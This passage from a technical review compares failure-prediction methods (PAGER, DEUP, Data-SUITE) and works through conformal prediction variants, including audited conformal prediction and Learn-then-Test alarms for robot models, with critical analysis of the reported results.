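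On the Levy function with gaps, DEUP had fewer false negatives than either version of PAGER (9.25% against 10.86% for Score 1 and 10.65% for Score 2), but about twice as many false positives. This was the only test in which Score 1 had more false negatives than a rival method, and it had more false positives than a rival only on the robot-arm data with gaps. Such consistent improvement over 18 tests is good evidence that the method works on shifts of this kind, whatever the exact percentage.

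Data-SUITE performed poorly, with a false-negative rate of 29% on drug–target interactions with gaps, clearly worse than random grouping. But Data-SUITE is designed to find records with inconsistent features, and the researchers had removed a range of outcomes from the training data. A patient or molecule can have consistent features even when its outcome falls outside the training range. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that Data-SUITE is unsuited to this task than that it fails at the task it was designed for.

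PAGER's levels also overlap, so some "low-risk" predictions have smaller errors than some "in-distribution" ones. The researchers measured the overlap by dividing a fairly large error in the in-distribution group (the 90th percentile) by a fairly small one in the low-risk group (the 10th percentile). If the groups were cleanly separated, the ratio would be below 1. With Score 1, it ranged from 2.6 to 26 over the 18 tests. This is a strict measure, and the ratios for DEUP and Data-SUITE were usually higher.

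Score 2 reduced this overlap in 14 of the 18 tests. Its false negative and false positive rates averaged 6.0% and 5.8%, slightly higher than Score 1's. It seems most useful when the inputs have changed. When the researchers blurred the rotated CIFAR-10 images or added frost, Score 2 had fewer false negatives and false positives than Score 1, and its advantage grew as the damage became more severe.

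PAGER also beat both rivals on Skillcraft, a dataset whose training and test players came from different leagues, and beat DEUP on three image tasks. Anchoring did not make the predictor itself worse. On the image tasks, the share of outcome variation that the network explained was equal to or slightly higher than with ordinary training in the familiar range, and 0.02 to 0.04 higher in the withheld range.

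### What extra labels change

Either method can use held-out labelled cases if the user has them. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested this on the drug–target data and on CIFAR-10 rotation. For PAGER, they used the extra cases to adjust its uncertainty so that its intervals contained 90% of outcomes. They also added them to the known cases from which Score 1 takes its largest error.

| Test and method | False negatives without extra data | False negatives with extra data | False positives without extra data | False positives with extra data |
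|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 rotation, DEUP | 14.90 | 4.64 | 15.22 | 6.08 |
| CIFAR-10 rotation, PAGER | 3.34 | 2.59 | 7.86 | 4.81 |
| Drug–target interactions, DEUP | 19.23 | 12.95 | 17.34 | 13.08 |
| Drug–target interactions, PAGER | 6.67 | 3.88 | 9.09 | 4.27 |

PAGER still outperformed DEUP in both cases, but on the images its advantage in false negatives shrank from 11.6 percentage points to about 2. DEUP with the extra labeled data also raised fewer false alarms on the images than PAGER without it. On the drug data, PAGER without the extra labeled data still did better than DEUP with it.

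In the main comparison, DEUP had to learn without the held-out errors that its developers consider necessary, at least on the drug–target data with tails and probably in the other tests. All of its published figures for that data are identical to those in its "no calibration" row here, even though the paper describes DEUP and Data-SUITE as relying on additional calibration data. The 55% reduction is therefore best understood as PAGER's advantage for someone with no spare labels. Someone who has several hundred labelled cases from the right population may find the two methods much closer in performance.

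The image results may also depend heavily on the setup. PAGER's false-negative rate on CIFAR-10 rotation is 3.34% in this test but 10.38% in the test that compared the combined method with its two halves. Different withheld ranges could explain the gap, though the paper doesn't give a reason.

### Run times and the second model

For 1,000 test cases from the simplest, one-input functions, on a single graphics processor, the researchers report these times:

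| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| PAGER, Score 1 | 1.55 |
| DEUP | 18.2 |
| Data-SUITE | 29.8 |
| PAGER, Score 2 | 40.9 |

They call these inference times, meaning the time taken to judge new cases after setup. Yet they attribute DEUP's time to training its error predictor, and Data-SUITE's to training and then calibrating an autoencoder. A hospital would do this setup once and then judge thousands of patients. If the figures include training, DEUP's time per patient could be far shorter than the table suggests, and Score 1's speed advantage could shrink or disappear.

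Score 1 only requires running the trained network, but many times for each case, once for every reference and once for every training outcome it tries to recover. Score 2 requires a search for an altered version of each new input, and it took about 26 times as long as Score 1.

Score 2 also weakens PAGER's claim to do without a second model, because it uses an autoencoder, a separate network trained on the same data as the predictor only to help judge inputs. Score 1 is the better choice for someone who uses PAGER to avoid building and maintaining a second model.

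### A fixed share of every batch

PAGER's levels are relative to the other cases in the batch. However good the predictor is, PAGER puts a quarter of the cases in the high group for uncertainty and a quarter in the high group for the other score. The paper calls the cut-offs "conditional quantile ranges", which suggests that PAGER divides the second score separately within each uncertainty group. If so, exactly one-sixteenth of every batch is high-risk, or about 63 patients in 1,000.

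Suppose that in a normal month every predicted stay is within half a day of the actual stay. PAGER still labels about 63 patients high-risk. The next month, a fault in the records system makes 600 predictions badly wrong, and PAGER again labels about 63. The ranking could be excellent both times, but nobody could tell from the labels that the second month's predictions were worse. The relative levels therefore suit a hospital that wants to choose a fixed number of cases to review, but not one that wants to know whether this month's predictions are good enough to use.

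The evaluation has the same limitation, because a fixed share of the test cases always fails, which suits a method that always flags a fixed share.

Ranking cases within a batch is also a problem when cases arrive one at a time. An undated account from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), where much of this work took place, describes plans to use PAGER in large physics simulations. A network would replace a slow calculation at each time step, and the simulation would return to the physics code whenever PAGER detected a failure. The threshold for detecting a failure would have to be set before the simulation starts, because there is no finished batch to rank. One option is to set it using earlier cases. Those cases don't need outcome labels if the threshold only has to identify unusually high scores, but they do if it has to correspond to a particular size of error.

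### Later work on anchoring

The same group reported the first serious problem in *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024). They trained image classifiers with between 5 and 50,000 reference images. Accuracy on corrupted images barely improved with more references, even though these should give the network more varied comparisons to learn from. With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion possible pairs, and training can cover only a small fraction of them. The researchers argue that the network may then ignore the reference and predict from the difference alone.

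They didn't test how this affects PAGER, but it could be damaging. If a network can recognise a training image from the difference alone, it may recover the known outcome without really using the new image as a reference. Score 1 would then be misleadingly low.

Their remedy is to replace the reference with zeros in a fifth to a quarter of the training batches, and to train the network to give every class the same probability in those batches. This discourages the network from making confident predictions from the difference alone. On CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest corruption, accuracy was 58.7% with ordinary training, 59.8% with the original form of anchoring and 67.3% with the remedy. The remedy also helped one vision transformer distinguish familiar images from a difficult set of new classes, raising the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.70, although the AUROC fell slightly on an easier set. A regression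 network has no classes to make equally likely, so the remedy would need to be adapted before PAGER could use it.

Huang and colleagues tested the uncertainty half of PAGER on a network that predicted the binding energy per particle of an atomic nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons. They trained the network on 2,789 nuclei in the region that experiments have measured, using energies from a theoretical model. The theoretical model also covers thousands of nuclei outside that region, so they could check the network's extrapolations. They compared an anchored network that used all 2,789 nuclei as references with an ensemble of 2,789 separately trained networks.

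For nuclei with 200 particles, the ensemble and the anchored network gave similar uncertainty up to five steps beyond the nearest training example. At eight steps the ensemble's uncertainty was about three times as large, and much farther out it was orders of magnitude larger. Some of the ensemble's networks fitted the training data well but extrapolated wildly. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ensemble greatly overestimates the uncertainty, and report that the anchored network's bands of ±3 standard deviations covered the true values.

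That conclusion may be slightly too favorable to anchoring. If many networks fit the data equally well but disagree far from it, the data do not determine the values there, and an ensemble should reflect that. The disagreement matters less for ranking predictions, because the uncertainty of both methods began to rise at about the same nucleus. The reduction in computation is also smaller than the change from 2,789 networks to one suggests. Huang and colleagues appear to pair every training nucleus with every reference in each pass through the data, which makes about 7.8 million pairs. The original method avoids this by drawing one random reference per example.

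Evidence from outside the Livermore group comes from a method closely related to anchoring. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) trains a model to judge whether two examples belong to the same class. To classify a new medical scan, for example, the model compares it with every training scan. If the model gives a 0.9 probability that the new scan matches a benign one, that comparison gives "benign" a probability of 0.9. If there are only two classes, a 0.4 probability that the new scan matches a malignant one gives "benign" a probability of 0.6. These two estimates average 0.75, and the spread between them indicates the model's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

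On 99 small datasets, this made the uncertainty estimates of decision trees much better at predicting their errors. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error had a median of 0.23 for ordinary trees and a mean of 0.56 for the paired version, and the share of datasets with a negative correlation fell from 29% to 5%. However, a single decision tree is a weak baseline. When the method was applied to an ensemble, such as a random forest, the estimate of ignorance improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results still show that comparison with training examples can produce useful uncertainty estimates without a neural network.

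None of these studies tests Score 1 or Score 2, or repeats the comparison with DEUP and Data-SUITE, so the evidence for the complete method still comes from its developers' experiments.

Other researchers use references to improve predictions outside the training data, which raises a question about what PAGER's uncertainty means. The patient of 50 can enter the network as (40, +10). The training data contain patients of 40 and pairs of patients ten years apart, but no patient of 50, so the combination is new. PAGER treats disagreement over such combinations as a warning, while bilinear transduction uses them to make predictions, choosing a reference so that the difference resembles those in the training data. *Known Unknowns* (2025) applies bilinear transduction to materials and molecules whose properties lie outside the training range, much as in PAGER's "tails" tests.

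Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Bilinear Flow Policy* for robots that must reach goals absent from their demonstrations. In five simulated tasks, their robots reached unseen goals 79% of the time, 2.63 times the rate of a comparable policy without references. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error on unseen goals is at most a constant multiple of the error on familiar ones. The two assumptions that matter most here are that the training data cover the difference between the new case and its reference, and that references and differences combine in a simple way to determine the right action.

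The first assumption lets Jung and colleagues compute a warning before the robot moves. If no available reference gives a familiar difference from the current input, the policy is less likely to be reliable. The second assumption is harder to check. Suppose a model predicts a 50-year-old patient's hospital stay using a 40-year-old as the reference. The prediction is right if ten more years add one day in hospital at every age, but wrong if the effect of age changes at 45, even though the ten-year difference is just as familiar.

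## Adding a guarantee with conformal calibration

A confidence score ranks cases, but a hospital can't tell from the ranking how often the model will be wrong. PAGER labels the same share of patients high-risk whether the model makes few errors that month or many, and a classifier that reports 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. On one view, such scores aren't ready for use until people can plan around them, as a radiologist can with a list of possible diagnoses that contains the true one 90% of the time.

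A conformal guarantee matters when someone has to decide whether it is safe to leave some scans unreviewed, or has to state an error rate before the system goes into use. A hospital that only wants to choose a fixed number of scans to review doesn't need one.

### Split conformal prediction with ten scans

Split conformal prediction doesn't change the trained predictor. It requires a labelled calibration set that wasn't used in training. Each case in the set gets a nonconformity score, which is high when the true outcome looks unusual for that input. For a classifier, a simple score is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class.

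Suppose a hospital runs its breast-scan classifier on ten scans with known diagnoses and gets these scores, in order:

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.72

The classifier gave the true class of the last scan a probability of only 0.28. The hospital now chooses the rate of misses it will accept, α, and computes the threshold:

q = the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score

Here n is the number of calibration cases, and the brackets mean rounding up. If α is 0.1, 0.9 × 11 is 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so q is the tenth score, 0.72. The prediction set for a new scan contains every class that scores 0.72 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.28. Scan A from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60 for benign, 0.39 for malignant and 0.01 for normal, gets the set "benign or malignant". Scan B, with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22, gets only "benign".

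A hospital that accepts a 20% miss rate would use the ninth score, 0.55, as the threshold, and scan A's set would shrink to "benign". For a 5% miss rate, the rule requires an eleventh score, but there are only ten. The threshold is then infinite and every scan's set contains all three classes, because ten cases are too few to support a 95% guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the new scan and the ten calibration scans being exchangeable, meaning that all eleven could equally well have come in any order. The score of the new scan's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from first to eleventh. The set misses the true class only when that score is the largest, which has a 1 in 11 chance, so coverage is about 90.9%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general result that coverage lies between 1 − α and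 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) as long as no scores tie. The same guarantee holds for a poor classifier, but its sets are larger.

This is marginal coverage, an average over new patients and over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. It can fail if the new patients come from a different population from the calibration patients.

### The ranking stays the same

This kind of calibration picks one threshold and compares every case's score with it. It doesn't change the scores or their order, so a failure score with an AUROC of 0.60 before calibration still has an AUROC of 0.60 afterwards.

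If a regression model predicts hospital stays, the nonconformity score can be the absolute error. With a threshold of 3 days, every patient then gets an interval of 3 days either side of the prediction. These intervals may well contain 90% of the true stays, but because they are all equally wide, they can't be used to identify which patients' predictions are less reliable. Dividing each error by an estimate of how hard that patient is to predict, as Data-SUITE does for its features, makes the widths vary, but ranking patients by width is only as good as that estimate.

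People often treat the size of a classifier's prediction set as a measure of uncertainty. It can disagree with the maximum softmax probability. At the 90% level, scan A gets two classes and scan B gets one, although B's top probability is lower. But set size still adds no information about a scan beyond the classifier's probabilities, and it is coarse, since a three-class problem has at most four possible sizes.

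Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, found a way to get at the model's ignorance by comparing two versions of the method. Full conformal prediction retrains the model on the calibration cases plus the new scan, once for each label the scan might have. Where there are few similar cases, one scan with the label "malignant" can pull the model strongly towards "malignant", so wrong labels enter the set easily. Under exact Bayesian training, which keeps every plausible version of the model and weights it by the evidence, they prove that

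variance of the label's probability = w × (w′ − w)

where w is the label's probability before the model trains on it and w′ the probability after. If training on "malignant" raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the variance is 0.04, so plausible versions of the model differ by about 0.2 in the probability they give. As a measure of ignorance, this did about as well as the best existing ones in many of their tests. The new information comes from retraining, though, and the hospital would have to retrain for every new scan and every candidate label, or approximate the result.

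### Right on average and wrong for a group

A conformal guarantee can hold across all patients while serving one group badly. Suppose a hospital's prediction sets are guaranteed to contain the truth for 90% of patients, and they do so for 900 of 1,000. The sets are right for 780 of the 800 patients scanned on scanner A (97.5%), but for only 120 of the 200 scanned on scanner B (60%).

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony et al., 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised 90% of the population during training and learned nothing that carries over to anyone else. Its prediction sets can still have 90% marginal coverage even if they miss the true label for everyone it hasn't memorised.

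A patient would like conditional coverage, which means 90% coverage among people with exactly the same features. In general, no method can guarantee this from finite data and still produce usefully small prediction sets. If the inputs include a continuous measurement, the calibration set almost certainly contains nobody with exactly the new patient's values, so the data can't rule out that outcomes at that point differ from outcomes elsewhere. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every point, whatever the true distribution, has to allow for this possibility everywhere, which makes its sets uselessly large. For example, a method could meet the guarantee by giving nine in ten patients, picked at random, a list of every possible diagnosis and giving the rest an empty list.

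One way around this problem is to assume that the outcome changes smoothly with the features, but this may be false. If the inputs can take only a few values, as when the only feature is the scanner, the hospital can instead calibrate separately for each value. Separate thresholds would fix the example above by giving scanner B a higher threshold and larger sets. However, staff would have to know beforehand that the scanner matters and have enough labelled cases from each one.

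### Auditing the predictor before calibrating

Audited conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026, finds the groups by training a second model. It starts with an already trained predictor and a smaller set of labelled cases from the deployment population, which it randomly splits in half. On the first half, it records whether the predictor was right and trains an audit model to estimate r(x), the probability of a right answer, much as ViLU does for CLIP. It uses the second half for calibration.

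The audit model in the experiments was a random forest, a large group of decision trees. Its inputs were the original features and most of the signals described in earlier sections, including maximum softmax probability, entropy, the top-two margin, and distances to the old training data. These signals are all optional, so a hospital without access to the old training data could leave out the distances.

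Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of using r(x) in the calibration step:

- **New probabilities.** The audit model replaces the predictor's confidence. If the predictor answers "tumour" and r(x) is 0.7, "tumour" gets a probability of 0.7 and "no tumour" gets 0.3. If r(x) is only 0.2, "no tumour" gets 0.8, so the final set can contradict the predictor. With more than two classes, the remainder goes to the other classes according to how often each turned out to be true after the same wrong answer. Ordinary split conformal prediction follows, with one threshold.
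- **Two thresholds.** The predictor's own probabilities stay, but cases with r(x) up to 0.7 get one threshold and cases above 0.7 another.
- **Overlapping groups.** This extends the idea to five cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9, and a regression finds thresholds that work on both sides of every cut-off at once.

The first version guarantees only marginal coverage. The other two also guarantee coverage within the groups that the audit model defines. In all three, unlike with a common threshold, the sets contain new information about which cases are risky. This information comes from the labels in the first half, and the calibration step turns it into a stated rate.

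The synthetic experiment had five classes and 100 features. The old predictor learned from 10,000 cases in which one feature determined the class. In part of the new population, the class had become completely random, so any predictor would be right only 20% of the time on those cases. (The paper gives this part as 10% of cases, but the averages in its results imply about 18%.) To cover 90% of these hard cases, the prediction sets must contain an average of 4.5 of the five classes. The table shows how many of the hard cases each method covered, and the average set size over all cases, with 200 and with 2,000 labelled cases.

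| Method | Hard cases covered, 200 labels | Average set size, 200 labels | Hard cases covered, 2,000 labels | Average set size, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 45% | 1.24 | 47% | 1.21 |
| Retrained predictor | 81% | 3.78 | 70% | 2.26 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 67% | 1.91 | 87% | 1.75 |
| Audit, two thresholds | 56% | 1.54 | 92% | 1.90 |
| Audit, overlapping groups | 74% | 2.22 | 93% | 1.91 |

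Every method covered about 90% of cases overall. Standard conformal prediction covered over 98% of the easy cases but fewer than half of the hard ones. More labels didn't change this, because the method applies a single threshold to both groups. Temperature scaling didn't help either. With 200 labels, the retrained predictor covered more of the hard cases than any other method, but only by listing nearly four of the five classes for easy and hard cases alike. Even with 5,000 labels, it covered only 73% of the hard cases.

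This experiment suits the audit very well because the old predictor is still perfect outside the random part, and the audit model only has to learn where that part begins. Retraining the predictor could not improve the answers.

Camelyon17 is a harder, more realistic test. The task is to find tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. The predictor was trained on images from one hospital, and 90% of the new population's images came from the same hospital and 10% from another. A predictor's true reliability on a real image is unknown, so Zhou and colleagues estimated it as the share of correct answers among the 50 most similar images in a separate set. The old predictor was right about 17% of the time on the least reliable group of images and about 53% on the middle group. The set sizes imply that these two groups together made up only about 5% of the images.

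| Method | Least reliable group covered, 500 labels | Middle group covered, 500 labels | Average set size, 500 labels | Least reliable group covered, 2,000 labels | Middle group covered, 2,000 labels | Average set size, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 20% | 62% | 1.04 | 24% | 68% | 1.04 |
| Retrained predictor | 89% | 76% | 1.25 | 91% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Audit, new probabilities | 79% | 77% | 1.05 | 90% | 85% | 1.03 |
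| Audit, two thresholds | 71% | 80% | 1.04 | 86% | 83% | 1.05 |
| Audit, overlapping groups | 84% | 87% | 1.09 | 88% | 84% | 1.06 |

All three audited versions improve greatly on standard conformal prediction and barely increase the average set size. The comparison with retraining is less one-sided than the paper suggests. On the least reliable images, the retrained predictor had higher coverage than every audited version at four of the five label counts tested (all except 300). But its sets were larger on average, so it would send more ordinary images to a pathologist unnecessarily.

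On the images where the old predictor was worst, though, the retrained predictor had smaller sets. With 500 labels they averaged 1.36 classes, compared with 1.82 for the version with overlapping groups. There are only two classes, so at 1.82 most of the audit's sets contained both "tumour" and "no tumour". Such a set includes the right answer and is a fair warning, but it doesn't help with the diagnosis. The retrained predictor had apparently learned some of the right answers. The audited version with new probabilities also did well here once it had 2,000 labels (90% coverage with an average size of 1.32), probably because it can reverse an answer that is usually wrong.

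Zhou and colleagues also seem to have retrained the predictor from scratch, using half of the labelled cases. A hospital would more likely adjust the network it already has, which they didn't test. Retraining looked much worse on a ten-class problem with everyday photographs, a tenth of them with heavily reduced contrast. With 2,000 labels, its sets averaged 5.6 classes, against 3.5 for the audit with new probabilities, and covered 81% of the least reliable images, against 89%. The better approach evidently depends on the problem. The researchers offer a procedure that sets aside some labelled cases, compares the two approaches on the cases the audit model rates as unreliable, and keeps the better one.

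### How far a wrong audit can hurt

The groups with guaranteed coverage are the ones that the audit model draws. A hospital cares about the patients for whom the predictor is truly unreliable, and the audit model will put some of them in the wrong group. Zhou and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

coverage in the true group ≥ 1 − α − (1 + α) × δ / p

Here p is the share of all cases that belong to the true group, and δ is the share that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the cut-off. If α = 0.1, the true group contains 20% of all cases, and the audit model misgroups 5% of all cases, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.90 − 1.1 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.625.

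The loss comes from two kinds of error by the audit model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are truly in the unreliable group, and the model puts 50 patients on the wrong side. If it wrongly added all 50 to the group, the group would have 250 members, and the sets could miss 10% of them, or 25. If it wrongly left out 50 true members, the sets might miss all 50. The bound adds these two counts, giving 75 misses among 200 patients, or 37.5%.

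The bound is somewhat pessimistic because the same 50 patients can't be both wrongly added and wrongly left out. In the worst case, all 50 are true members left out. The group then has 150 members with up to 15 misses, which makes 65 misses in total and a coverage of 67.5%, still far below 90%.

The guarantee is weakest for small groups, because δ is a share of all cases and is divided by p. If 5% of all cases are misgrouped and the true group makes up 10% of cases, the guarantee is 0.35. If the group makes up only 5%, there is no guarantee. Unreliable cases are often rare, as they were in Camelyon17, so the theorem guarantees little for the cases that matter most. A hospital also can't compute δ, since it would need to know the true reliability of its predictor for every patient. The experimental results are a better reason to trust the method than the theorem is.

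### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

Limiting a single error rate is not always enough. For example, a robot's operator needs limits on both false alarms and missed failures, because an alarm that never goes off has no false alarms and one that always goes off misses no failures.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (November 2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations to give a failure score at every step of a task. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", into the movements of a robot arm. An alarm goes off the first time the score reaches a threshold, and it counts as early if it comes no later than the mistake.

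Of the three methods compared for setting the threshold, max-conformal calibration takes the highest score from each successful calibration run and applies the quantile rule to these scores. Functional conformal calibration lets the threshold change during the task. Both use only successful runs, so they limit false alarms but don't guarantee that failures will be detected.

Learn-then-Test uses the failed runs too. The user sets two targets, such as false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs and early alarms on at least 35% of failed ones. The method goes through 181 candidate thresholds and accepts one only if its results on the calibration runs would be very unlikely for a threshold that missed either target. With 80 successful runs and a 20% target, for example, it would accept a threshold that raised false alarms on six of them, since a true rate of 20% would produce six or fewer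 only about 0.2% of the time. It would reject a threshold with seven, whereas max-conformal calibration would allow about 15. With at least 90% probability, every threshold that Learn-then-Test accepts meets both targets, but it may accept none.

The comparison covers 14 runs on a simulated set of tasks. Each run has its own split into training, calibration and test data. The table shows the number of runs in which the actual false-alarm rate stayed within the target. For Learn-then-Test, that number is out of the runs in which it gave a threshold.

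| False-alarm target | Learn-then-Test gave a threshold | Met on familiar tasks: Learn-then-Test | Met on familiar tasks: max-conformal | Met on familiar tasks: functional | Met on new tasks: Learn-then-Test | Met on new tasks: max-conformal | Met on new tasks: functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 14 | – | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | – | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
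| 20% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 40% | 10 of 14 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

On familiar tasks, Learn-then-Test met both the false-alarm and early-alarm targets every time it gave a threshold. None of the guarantees extends to new tasks, but Learn-then-Test also did much better there than the conformal methods. The paper puts the conformal methods' success rate on new tasks at 21% or less, but its full results include somewhat higher rates: 29% for functional conformal calibration at the 15% target and up to 50% at the 10% target, where Learn-then-Test gave no threshold.

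This comparison is unfair to the conformal methods because they only guarantee the average false-alarm rate over many calibration sets. Max-conformal calibration met that guarantee on familiar tasks. Its average rate was 19.2% at the 20% target and never exceeded any target by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the average is right at the target, roughly half of the individual runs will be above it. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, which applies to the particular threshold the operator will use.

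Learn-then-Test meets its guarantee largely by being stricter. With a 20% target, it had false alarms on 10.4% of successful runs and early alarms on 58% of failures. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% target had 9.3% and 53%. On new tasks the two were almost the same, at 15.5% and 37% for Learn-then-Test and 15.6% and 35% for max-conformal calibration. The averages for Learn-then-Test leave out the runs without a threshold, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it seems an operator could get most of the benefit by using the simpler max-conformal method and halving the target. We should expect this if both methods use the same underlying score and differ only in the threshold.

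The refusals are harder to get any other way. At the 10% target, Learn-then-Test found no threshold in any of the 14 runs, and at each of the other targets it found none in four to seven runs. An operator learns from a refusal, before the robot is in use, that the evidence doesn't support the guarantee, but not whether the probe is too weak or there are too few calibration runs. The number of refusals also depends on the early-alarm target. For each false-alarm target, Podolinsky and colleagues used the most demanding early-alarm target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half of the runs. An easier one would have led to fewer refusals.

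Having both limits lets the operator work out how far to believe an alarm. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the guaranteed share of failures with an early alarm, and α the limit on false alarms, then

share of alarms that are real ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

About 58% of the runs in this study failed. With β = 0.35 and α = 0.2, at least 71% of alarms are real. A robot in a factory should fail much less often. If it fails in 5% of runs, the same two limits guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are real, and staff would probably start to ignore them.

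### Finding where the sets miss

No method can guarantee even coverage across all cases, so users have to check for groups with low coverage. The usual check divides the test cases into groups and computes the coverage of each. It needs many cases per group, and it doesn't detect low coverage among cases that are spread across the chosen groups. Another check searches for the slice of the data with the lowest coverage. With limited data, it tends to find slices that contain several misses by chance, a problem shared by searches for failing subgroups.

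Braun and colleagues turn the check into a prediction task. They record whether each test case's prediction set contained the truth, then train a classifier to predict this from the case's features. If coverage is 90% everywhere, the features don't help, and no classifier can do better than predicting a 90% probability for every case. If a classifier does better on cases it wasn't trained on, coverage isn't 90% everywhere.

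The two scanners show how the measure works. Answering 0.9 for every patient gives an average squared error of 0.09. A classifier that has noticed the scanner answers 0.975 for scanner A and 0.60 for scanner B, and its average squared error is 0.0675. The difference, 0.0225, is exactly the average squared distance between the actual coverage and 90%:

0.8 × (0.975 − 0.9)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.9)² = 0.0225

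The same comparison with a different loss function gives the average absolute distance, which here is 0.12, or 12 percentage points. In an illustration in the paper, it was about 0.076 for a basic conformal method and 0.015 for one that adapts to the input.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to predict hits and misses, and it reports undercoverage and overcoverage separately. For the two scanners, undercoverage and overcoverage each contribute 0.06. Coverage is 30 points below target for scanner B's patients, who make up a fifth of the total, and 7.5 points above target for scanner A's, who make up the other four-fifths. The two contributions are always equal when overall coverage is exactly on target, but undercoverage endangers patients, while overcoverage wastes the radiologists' time on unnecessarily large sets.

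They mainly use this to choose between methods. In simulations where they could calculate the true coverage at every input, they ranked nine ways of making prediction intervals, using half of 2,000 cases to build the intervals and half to check them. The rank correlation with the true order averaged between 0.70 and 0.80 across four settings. When the noise varied strongly from case to case, which is when the choice matters most, 92% of the methods ranked in the top three belonged there. In the simplest setting, the figure was 58%, mainly because several methods were almost equally good.

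The trained model can also flag individual cases whose estimated coverage is well below 90%, so it serves as a failure predictor for the prediction sets. Like other second models, it needs its own labelled cases, and at 90% coverage the prediction set misses the true answer in only about one in ten of them.

The two measures err in different directions. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* averages the estimated gaps, so noisy estimates can make a method with even coverage look uneven. The measure from Braun and colleagues counts a gap only if it improves predictions on held-out cases, so apart from sampling error it understates the problem. A result near zero on this measure may mean that coverage is even, or that the classifier was too weak to identify the patients with poor coverage.

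## Whether labels must come from the population where the model is used

A conformal guarantee that holds at one hospital can fail badly at another. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers to recognise chronic kidney disease using records from an Indian hospital, and calibrated their prediction sets for 90% coverage. On held-out patients from the same hospital, the sets contained the right answer for 80% to 98% of patients, depending on the classifier. On patients from Boston, coverage was 25% or lower for all five classifiers.

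The Boston test was small and unusually hard. Its data come from a free demonstration set of 100 patients, meant for workshops and testing software. Eniolade kept the 97 patients with a measurement of creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Only 23 of them (24%) had the disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data. Seven of the 24 features were missing for every Boston patient, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data.

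Logistic regression gave every Boston patient the same diagnosis and was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who were ill, so it had probably classified everyone as ill. This is strange because Eniolade determined who was ill with an equation that uses creatinine, which was also one of the classifier's inputs. Part of the failure may therefore come from how the two datasets were joined. Eniolade presents the result as a stress test, and it is a poor guide to what usually happens when a model moves between hospitals. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, coverage fell only from 90.4% to 84.2% on a second collection of images.

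New labels can restore coverage. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on 1,000 labelled images from a second collection, and coverage on another 1,000 was 90.2% against a 90% target. Audited conformal prediction, from Zhou and colleagues, also relies on labels from the deployment population, while Data-SUITE checks new records without outcome labels. The disagreement is over whether old labels and unlabelled new inputs can replace new labels.

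### Two hospitals with identical scans

Without further assumptions, labels from another population are not enough to produce useful prediction sets. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, July 2026) proved this for class-by-class coverage, which requires the sets to contain "malignant" for 90% of malignant scans, "benign" for 90% of benign scans, and so on for any other class.

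The proof compares two populations with the same inputs but different hidden labels. Suppose North and South hospitals each take 1,000 scans, and the two collections look exactly alike, with 900 ordinary scans and 100 that have an unfamiliar texture. At both hospitals, 100 of the ordinary scans are malignant, and the classifier gives 90 of those a probability of malignancy of at least 0.30. It gives each textured scan a probability of 0.02. The textured scans are all benign at North, where the texture is a harmless artefact, but all malignant at South, where it comes from a new kind of tumour.

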